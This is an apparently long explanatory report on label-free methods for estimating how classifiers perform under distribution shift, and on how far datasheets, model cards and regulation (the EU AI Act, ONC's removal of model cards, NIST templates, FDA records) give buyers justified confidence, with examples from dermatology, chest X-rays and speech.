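Classifiers usually attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to each answer. The simplest way to estimate accuracy on new data is to average these confidences, but models are often overconfident on unfamiliar data. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that methods of this type tend to overestimate how well radar detectors perform once conditions change.

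Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a correction called average thresholded confidence (ATC). Suppose a classifier has these confidences on ten patients at each of two hospitals:

| | Confidences |
|---|---|
| Original hospital | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.76, 0.68, 0.58 |
| New hospital | 0.98, 0.94, 0.91, 0.85, 0.79, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66, 0.61, 0.55 |

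1. The original hospital has the diagnoses and finds that eight of the ten answers were right.
2. It chooses a threshold that eight of the ten confidences exceed, such as 0.72.
3. At the new hospital, six of the ten confidences exceed 0.72, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 60%.

The average confidence at the new hospital is 77%, which would have been a much more optimistic estimate.

The threshold doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. At the original hospital, ATC might have counted a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.95 as correct and a right answer at 0.58 as wrong, so the two offset each other. ATC works only if such cases keep offsetting each other at the new hospital. If the classifier labels a disease it wasn't trained on as melanoma, with confidence above the threshold, ATC counts those answers as correct.

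Garg and colleagues measured the average difference between estimated and true accuracy on many datasets. Two of them, Living-17 and Nonliving-26, test a model on broad categories of object, using either the varieties it learned from or new ones. For example, a model might learn "dog" from some breeds and then be tested on others.

| Average error in points | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
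| New versions of ImageNet | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Satellite photographs | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Living-17, familiar varieties | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new varieties | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, familiar varieties | 16.1 | 10.3 |
| Nonliving-26, new varieties | 29.9 | 18.3 |

ATC was better in every row, but its errors were largest when the inputs included kinds of things missing from the model's training data, which is the situation a coverage statement is meant to warn about. An estimate wrong by 11 or 18 points is too rough to rule out most of the performance gaps found in dermatology or speech.

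### Why no method works for every change

Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled data under every kind of change. In an invented example, a classifier flags any X-ray with a certain shadow. At the original hospital, half of the patients are sick, and the shadow appears in 90% of the sick and 40% of the healthy, so the classifier is right 75% of the time. At a new hospital, 45% of the X-rays show the shadow.

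The new hospital may see fewer patients with shadows, while a shadow is as strong a sign of disease as before. In that case, 39% of its patients are sick and the classifier is right 78% of the time. Or the disease may be rarer there but look the same in those who have it, in which case 10% are sick and accuracy is 63%. The X-rays and the classifier's confidences could be identical in both cases, so the hospital can't tell which estimate is right without diagnosing some patients.

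Researchers get around this by assuming one kind of change. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), most methods assume that the link between an input and its correct answer stays the same. The second possibility at the new hospital breaks that assumption, and earlier studies of skin disease found such a difference in how common diseases were.

### Agreement between models

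Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use the agreement between neural networks instead of one network's confidence. Measuring how often two networks give the same answer doesn't require knowing the right one. Baek and colleagues plotted each pair's agreement on new data against its agreement on the original data, and the points often fell on a straight line. When they did, the networks' accuracy on new data, plotted against their accuracy on the original data, followed almost the same line.

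For example, suppose pairs agreeing on 90% of the original cases agree on 80% of the new ones, and pairs agreeing on 80% of the original cases agree on 65% of the new ones. A network with 85% accuracy on the original data should then be about 72.5% accurate on the new data. (Baek and colleagues stretch the percentage scale before fitting the line, which changes the numbers slightly.) Where the linear relationship held, the average error was two percentage points or less.

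The linear relationship did not hold for images of cancer tissue or photographs from wildlife cameras. In both cases, the agreement points were also scattered, so a user would have seen without any labels that the estimate was unreliable. Few of the other methods give such a warning, though the warning may not always work. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes a theory in which agreement no longer tracks accuracy when the balance between common and rare features changes.

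### STAMP ranks models, not people

*STAMP*, from September 2026, describes a way to rank models before anyone has collected data from the new setting. The researchers show a model pairs of images of the same kind of object and measure how much its outputs differ, then do the same with pairs of different kinds:

score = 1 − (average squared difference for same-kind pairs / average squared difference for different-kind pairs)

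If the averages are 0.2 and 0.8, the score is 0.75. If the first average rises to 0.4, the score falls to 0.5. A high score means the model's output depends mostly on what the object is, not on lighting, angle or background. Such a model should work better on unfamiliar photographs.

The researchers used ImageNet pictures to compute STAMP scores for 27 models, then compared the scores with the models' accuracy on 1,600 pictures from Dollar Street. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly, was 0.940 (95% confidence interval 0.870 to 0.972). Ordinary ImageNet accuracy, which developers routinely publish, had a rank correlation of 0.902, so it already provided most of the ranking.

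The ranking was less reliable for low-income homes (0.777) than for high-income ones (0.873). Monthly incomes in this sample ran from $210 to $1,841, while the full collection goes down to about $27, so the test excluded the poorest homes.

A score can rank models almost perfectly without showing whom they fail. Suppose three models recognise 60%, 65% and 70% of objects overall, but 40%, 41% and 42% in poor homes. A score that ranked them correctly would lead a buyer to the best model, but the buyer still wouldn't know that it fails to recognise most objects in poor homes. In the Dollar Street test, models with higher scores also tended to have wider percentage-point gaps between high- and low-income homes (a correlation of 0.752).

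STAMP ranked chest X-ray models no better than the developer's own test results did. Across 44 models and four outside collections, its average rank correlation was 0.715, compared with 0.727 for AUROC on the original hospital's images. Both did much better than ATC (0.380) and agreement between models (0.320), which suggests that a method can estimate accuracy well on everyday photographs and still rank medical models badly.

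*Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a rank correlation of up to 0.943 for chest X-ray models at new hospitals. It compared only six models, so 0.943 means the order was right except for two neighbouring models that were swapped. This method, too, would help a hospital choose a model but not decide which patients need a second opinion.

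### Distance between training and new data

Another approach is to measure how far the new data lie from the training data. Researchers usually compare the model's representations of the two sets, much as Alloula and colleagues did to judge which groups' data were worth collecting.

The distance between training and deployment data doesn't necessarily match the loss of accuracy. A new scanner might make every image slightly brighter, which would increase the distance without changing any of the model's answers. A new disease in 2% of patients would hardly change the average image, but the model might miss every case. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) found that most distance measures were useful for predicting the effect of artificial changes, but that averaging the model's confidence worked better for natural ones. A distance measure that works on artificially blurred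 images may therefore work less well on images from another hospital.

*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) describes a method that comes closer to forecasting which patients a model will serve worse. The method digitally alters X-rays to resemble images from a different scanner or group of patients, then tests the model on them. It correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall in every comparison between scanners and in 83% of comparisons between demographic groups, while guessing would be right about half the time. The software presumably needs real examples to learn how another group's images look, so it can't do much to predict performance for a group with no images in the data.

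*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a statistical test that searches for any sizeable subgroup with an unacceptably large drop in performance. The test therefore detects harm, whereas a distance measure only shows how much the data differ. But it also checks whether outcomes have changed, so it needs outcomes from the new setting, and the hospital still has to run a local test.

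### Counting concepts in the training data

If the training data are public, anyone can compute coverage without relying on the makers to declare it, and in much finer detail than a list of countries. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) did this for 4,029 concepts, mostly objects such as "goldfish" or "hat", in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They searched the captions of five large image collections for each word, used software to find the object in the images, and counted the examples where both matched. Checking the images matters because the caption and image had no concept in common in 5% to 36% of the examples, depending on the collection.

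Each tenfold increase in a concept's training examples raised accuracy on that concept by about the same amount. If a model recognised 40% of objects with 1,000 examples and 50% of those with 10,000, the trend would predict 60% for those with 100,000. The pattern held after Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, and in a model trained entirely on artificial images and captions.

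They then used the counts to predict that models would do worse on rare concepts. They picked 290 of the rarest, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, collected 130,000 new pictures of them and tested 40 models. Accuracy was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet. Some of the drop may have another cause, since a tropical kingbird is probably hard to tell from similar birds however many pictures a model has seen. The drop also seemed to be smaller for larger models.

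The link between counts and accuracy was much weaker for the household objects that Gustafson and colleagues studied, but the two results are compatible. Udandarao and colleagues averaged over many concepts with similar counts, which hides differences between individual concepts, and their concepts probably covered a much wider range of counts. Counts are better for finding a group of risky concepts than for predicting accuracy on any one of them.

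Forecasting failures in Nigerian kitchens would require counting stoves by country, as Basu and colleagues did for houses, flags and other objects. The counts depend heavily on the method used to assign countries. When Basu and colleagues matched words against a list of the world's place names, only 24% of the countries they assigned in one test were correct, because a word such as "Buffalo" may mean an animal. With a language model and a geographical database, 97% were correct. The counts also depend on the language of the captions. South America accounted for 1.8% of the places in English captions but 26.4% in Spanish ones. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) more cautiously assigns a country only when the text points to just one. No method of this kind can place an image whose caption doesn't mention a location.

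Companies often keep their training data private, so outsiders can't count how often a concept appears in it. An open collection may serve as a rough substitute. Udandarao and colleagues compared several collections and found that concepts that were rare in one tended to be rare in the others (correlations of 0.63 to 0.97). Models trained on private data also did worse on a set of 290 rare concepts.

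### Where documentation still helps

Nobody can test every group, but documentation helps testers decide where to start. Whisper's published training hours for each language are the best example. Testing the 22 languages with under 100 hours first would have found all 18 failures, whereas testing 22 of the 42 languages at random would have found about nine.

If a skin model's documentation lists few patients with dark skin, or doesn't give a figure, a hospital can include more of those patients in its test. If the documentation lists no eczema, the hospital can include more patients with eczema. It can also distrust a high accuracy estimate from ATC for these groups, since ATC is least accurate for kinds of cases missing from the training data.

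Part of the sample should still be ordinary cases chosen at random. Testers who looked only where the documentation was thin would have had no reason to try Whisper on recordings with long silences, or to check the lighting in a clinic whose patients matched the training data.

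## How much assurance can a buyer or regulator draw from documentation?

Documentation can help testers decide where to start only if someone reads it and acts on it. Beyond a starting point for tests, buyers and regulators often want assurance, meaning justified confidence that a system will perform acceptably in a stated use. Several laws now require developers to describe their training data, though the US government is about to drop one of the most detailed requirements.

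### Engineers with and without a datasheet

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether a datasheet helps people notice problems in unfamiliar data. The 23 participants worked in or were studying machine learning. Each had about 25 minutes to plan a face recognition system for a chain of jewellery shops that wanted to spot repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. They thought aloud while Boyd recorded their screens.

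Everyone received the same 171 photographs. Boyd had chosen them so that 89% appeared to show white people and 71% appeared to show men. Eleven participants, picked at random, also received a datasheet that described the source of the photographs as heavily male and white. Ten of the eleven read at least part of it.

| Raised without prompting | With datasheet (11 people) | Without datasheet (12 people) |
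|---|---|---|
| Any ethical issue | 7 | 4 |
| Biased training data | 5 | 4 |

The first row favours the datasheet, but with groups this small, a difference at least that large in its favour would occur about 15% of the time by chance. That row also includes concerns about privacy and about falsely accusing shoppers. The second row is closer to what a coverage statement is for, and there the datasheet made almost no difference.

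One participant without a datasheet raised the problem of racial bias in face recognition almost immediately, but after looking through the photographs thought they were "almost uniformly distributed". A count would have corrected that impression. This is only one person, but it suggests that people can know about a problem in general and still miss it in a particular dataset.

In interviews afterwards, Boyd eventually asked the participants directly whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues. By the end, all 12 people without a datasheet had named at least one. The only participant who named none had been given a datasheet but hadn't read it. Asking the question in a project meeting might therefore achieve much of what the datasheet did.

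Participants who noticed the imbalance disagreed about how to fix it. Some wanted the photographs to match the shops' customers, some wanted them to match the American population, and others wanted equal numbers from each group. Two considered digitally darkening pictures of light-skinned people. All four participants who suggested finding a different dataset had received the datasheet.

The experiment took place in July 2020, during protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race may have been on participants' minds more than usual. Nobody trained or tested a model, so the experiment measured what participants noticed, not whether they would have prevented a failure. The datasheet also described the imbalance openly, which few published cards do.

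### Model cards and downloads

Liang and colleagues ran a larger experiment on Hugging Face. They wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. They then compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the change with those of 92 similar models whose documentation they left alone.

Liang and colleagues added the cards in two batches. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change in the comparison group. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, about the same as the comparison group's 2.4%. They suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But the batches were only a week apart, and the holiday fell within three weeks of both, so it doesn't easily explain why only the second batch showed an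 effect.

Even a reliable increase in downloads would be ambiguous evidence about safety. It could mean that people found models that suited them, or just that a well-presented page attracted more people. A useful card can also reduce downloads, for example if a hospital decides against using a skin classifier after reading that it was never tested on dark skin.

In interviews, practitioners who had filled in documentation forms often didn't see what the questions had to do with responsible AI. They also found it hard to judge what someone unfamiliar with the dataset would need to know. They wanted forms that fitted into their existing tools and were filled in automatically where possible. These interviews help explain why documents are thin, but they don't show whether better ones would catch more failures.

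### European rules on representative data

The EU's AI Act comes close to requiring coverage by law. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which include hiring software and many medical devices. Article 10 requires the data used to train and test these systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative. The data must also take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" where the system will be used, as far as its purpose requires.

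Developers have to describe the data in a technical file, including its source, its main characteristics and how they selected it. Authorities can demand this file. Buyers receive instructions for use, which should give the system's performance on particular groups where appropriate.

Article 42 allows regulators to presume that a system meets the Act's requirement about its setting if its developers trained and tested it on data reflecting that setting. This presumption doesn't extend to accuracy, which the Act covers in a separate article. A system can perform badly even in a place that supplied some of its training data. The skin cancer algorithms in the 2019 competition were trained partly on images from Barcelona, but still did badly on a Barcelona test set chosen to resemble everyday practice.

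The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Until the rules apply to a product, its buyer may have to obtain this information by contract.

The Act also requires companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training content. This duty began in August 2025 for new models. The summary focuses on where the content came from, partly so that copyright holders can enforce their rights. California's training data law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their datasets that includes sources, approximate size and collection dates. It does not require a breakdown by country, accent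 or skin type, so a company could comply without telling buyers how much Nigerian English its model had learned from.

### The end of the American model card requirement

Since January 2025, American rules have required something much closer to a model card for predictive tools that developers supply as part of certified health record software, such as a tool that predicts which hospital patients will develop sepsis. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes the 31 items that developers had to make available to users. These included who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was intended for, what data it was trained on, how the developers had validated it and how they would monitor it.

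On October 26, 2026, the federal health technology office (ONC, for a time called ASTP) finalised a rule that removes the model card requirement. The rule also ends developers' duty to apply risk management to these tools. Both changes take effect on December 28. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that ONC had proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria and removed only 14, but kept its proposal to drop the model card.

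ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) presents the rule as a way to reduce developers' burden and encourage competition. According to Nonalgorithmic, the office argued that clinicians rarely opened model cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The government's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings covers the entire rule, so it doesn't show what the cards cost.

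A large majority of the public comments opposed removing the requirement. Some commenters argued that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff responsible for purchasing, governance and safety, who would read a card before a tool went into use. This is a good answer to ONC's point about clinicians, because a purchasing team might open a card only once, but that reading could decide whether thousands of patients encounter the tool. But the argument doesn't show that such readings have prevented failures. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change.

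Many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, so a hospital that wants the 31 items will have to require them in its purchase contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends requiring them again with every model update. Large hospitals have lawyers who can negotiate such terms, but small ones, which are also less likely to test the models they buy, may have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

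In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance for software that does count as a medical device. It recommended that makers explain how well their data represent the intended patients and report performance by subgroup, and it included an example model card. FDA guidance isn't binding. In August 2026, the agency asked for comments on a discussion paper about the "unique risks" of generative AI in patient care, according to *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (Reuter, 2026).

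### NIST's draft templates

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards for the US government, published draft templates for documenting datasets and models in July 2026 (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*). The templates are voluntary, and NIST plans to submit a revised version to international standards bodies.

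The basic templates require only enough information to identify the dataset or model. A more detailed default version adds further fields:

| Information | Status in the default version |
|---|---|
| Where the data came from | Recommended |
| How the makers selected examples | Optional |
| Coverage gaps and other limits of a dataset | Recommended if the maker knows of some that users might not |
| Checks that a dataset suits its intended task, including its distribution | Required if the dataset has a defined task |
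| Model results broken down into parts, such as groups | Optional |
| Model results under changed conditions | Optional |
| Testing by outsiders | Optional |

The dataset template has no separate field for the data's breakdown by country or demographic group. The closest thing to a required coverage statement is the check on whether a dataset suits its task, but makers can decide which groups to examine.

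The condition on coverage gaps could also reward makers for not checking their data. The template recommends that a company disclose a gap if it has counted skin types and found very few dark-skinned patients, but a company that never recorded skin type may not know of any gap to disclose. Most public skin image collections do not record skin type.

Amironesei and Dunietz allow anyone to write a stricter version of their draft for a particular field. A version for medical images could require a record of skin type, camera and diagnosis. It would still describe datasets and models but not the products that contain them, because the draft excludes whole systems and any steps added after the model. Those steps may include applying the cut-off score that turns a skin classifier's output into a referral. ModelDerm and DeepDerm missed more cancers on dark skin partly because they used one cut-off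 for everyone, and a complete record of the training data would not have shown what that cut-off was.

### What FDA records show about cleared devices

Even AI medical devices that have passed federal review often have little public information about the patients in their studies. Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) examined the public FDA documents for 692 AI devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. The documents reported the race or ethnicity of the people studied for only 3.6% of devices (about 25), omitted their ages for 81.6%, and gave no socioeconomic information for 99.1%.

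These counts cover only published information. A company may have given the FDA more than appears in the public summary, and a device with no published demographics may work equally well for everyone. But a hospital can't tell from the summary whether either is true, so for most of these devices it couldn't use data coverage to predict where they will fail.

A second study, by Lee and colleagues (2025), found that AI devices with no reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. It covered 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024, 60 of which were involved in a total of 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement.

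This is one of the few findings that connect what a company documented with what happened in use. Clinical validation may well prevent recalls, since testing on patients should catch some faults before launch. But the companies that skipped validation also differed from the rest in ways that could affect recalls. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices and accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. They may sell more units, which gives faults more chances to appear, and may have larger departments for handling complaints and reporting problems.

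Suppose public companies have 10% of their devices recalled and private companies have 1%, whether or not they validated them. Public companies also skip validation more often. Unvalidated devices would then be recalled more often than validated ones, even though validation made no difference.

| | Not validated | Recalled | Validated | Recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public companies | 400 | 40 | 100 | 10 |
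| Private companies | 200 | 2 | 300 | 3 |
| Total | 600 | 42 (7.0%) | 400 | 13 (3.3%) |

Overall, devices without validation are recalled about twice as often, but within each type of company the rates are identical. A buyer who demanded validation from a public company because of the overall rates would gain nothing. Comparing devices within the same type of company would remove this distortion, but not others, such as differences in how long devices had been on sale, how many patients they had been used on or how complicated they were.

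Recalls are also an imperfect measure of failure. A company that monitors its product carefully may recall it for a fault that a less careful company would never notice. If a classifier misses cancers in a small group of patients and no one checks, there will be no recall. Clinical validation also differs from a coverage statement. A company can test a device on real patients without recording their skin type, as Birmingham's hospitals often did with DERM, so the recall study can't show whether documenting groups would help.

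### From a document to justified confidence

Suppose a vendor states that 30% of the photographs used to train its skin classifier show skin types V and VI. A clinic with many dark-skinned patients might take this as a reason to trust the classifier. That conclusion follows only if all four steps in the reasoning hold.

| Link | What a document can support | What else the clinic needs |
|---|---|---|
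| The statement is true | How the makers assigned skin types, and who checked | Someone independent to inspect the data |
| The groups are the relevant ones | Figures for several traits, such as diagnosis and camera as well as skin type | Evidence about which traits affect this model |
| Coverage affects performance | Test results for each group, or a measured relation between data and errors | Evidence that better coverage brought acceptable results |
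| The use matches | The setting the makers had in mind and the equipment they used | A description of its own patients, equipment and staff |

The first link could fail if the makers judged skin type from photographs taken in varied lighting. An auditor could check a sample of the labels, but the clinic usually can't. If the makers publish their method, others can at least challenge the figure, which they couldn't do with only a percentage.

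The second could fail if the photographs of dark skin mostly show eczema but the clinic wants to detect cancer. The vendor's 30% would then be accurate but almost irrelevant. A longer document that broke down diagnoses by skin type would help, though the clinic might still not know whether the disease, the camera or the skin tone most affected this model's accuracy.

Documentation offers the least support for the third link. More photographs of dark skin may not help if doctors mislabelled them, or if the model already represents the disease in much the same way on all skin tones. Readers can check how Whisper's errors vary with its training hours because its makers published both. If a vendor publishes only the training percentages, its customers have to assume that those percentages are related to the model's errors.

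For the fourth link, the vendor can describe its side of the comparison but can't know the clinic's. The clinic may photograph lesions with a phone where the vendor used a dermatoscope, or let the classifier discharge patients whom the vendor expected a doctor to see. These differences can matter even if the patients are alike.

If the clinic is 80% confident in each of the argument's four links, assuming the earlier ones hold, it should be only about 41% confident in the whole argument (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The remaining 59% is the probability that at least one link is false. The classifier might still work in that case, but the vendor's 30% would no longer be a good reason to expect it to.

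A local test with confirmed diagnoses avoids much of this reasoning, though the clinic has to repeat it when the vendor changes the software.

Documentation is more useful for deciding to withhold confidence in a model than for deciding to trust it. A single gap is enough reason for the clinic to ask for more evidence, whereas trusting the classifier on the basis of its documentation requires every link between the documents and its performance to hold. For example, NICE required a second read for patients with skin types V and VI because the evidence on DERM for those patients was thin.

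### The case for documentation as accountability

Documentation that doesn't predict failures can still be useful if it makes someone accountable. If a vendor puts a coverage figure in writing, a customer, journalist or court can later establish whether it was wrong. Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets partly for this reason. A hospital can also compare the document it received before purchase with the tool's record in use, and Nonalgorithmic describes the value of the American model card this way.

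Amironesei and Dunietz expect people to act differently when documentation will expose their decisions, so a company's staff may change their behavior before publishing a document that outsiders will read. They also say that writing down how a set of tests covers the intended uses can reveal cases that nobody has tested. A team that has to enter "unknown" under skin type, for example, might decide to find out which skin types its data includes. These effects are plausible, but neither Boyd's experiment nor the one on downloads tested them, because both studied people who read documents, not those who had to write them.

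Accountability also depends on records of what a system did. Nonalgorithmic contrasts the model card decision with a Medicare pilot in six American states, in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained government records of the pilot through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved about 58% of them, which raised the total to 84%.

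Those reversals may not all have been errors, since a cautious system might approve only the clearest requests and leave the rest to people. But the figures show how much patients depended on human review, which a description of the training data could not have shown. The records, which were not public until the lawsuit, also show that the government had sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors for problems including late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials.

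### When paperwork stands in for testing

Critics worry that organisations will treat a completed document as proof that a system is safe. Liang and colleagues took about 40 minutes to write a model card, while testing a skin classifier can take months and require hundreds of biopsies. A manager with a deadline and a checklist may therefore accept the card and postpone the test.

Amironesei and Dunietz observe that outsiders may trust a model more just because they know its makers went through a documentation process, even if they never see the result. That helps a company seeking customers but is a hazard for buyers, because the extra trust would be the same whether the documents revealed good coverage or none.

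Rules can encourage uninformative documentation if inspectors check only that each field is filled in. Developers on Hugging Face have left many headings empty, and a legal duty to fill them might produce sentences such as "performance may vary across populations", which are true of every model. A regulator would learn more by choosing a few statements and asking to see the data behind them.

Defenders of documentation can reply that weak enforcement is a reason to improve enforcement. Without a document, a regulator would have no statements to check, and a hospital would know less about which groups to test. This is a fair objection to ONC's decision to remove the requirement entirely, but a less persuasive defence of templates that make results for each group optional.

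A buyer can make the substitution harder by writing the test into the purchase contract. A hospital buying a skin classifier could require the vendor to report both the percentage of photographs and the number of confirmed cancers for each skin type, and to write "not recorded" where it has no figure. The contract could also make final payment depend on the classifier's sensitivity in a sample of the hospital's own patients, with extra cases from the groups for which the vendor had few or no confirmed cancers.
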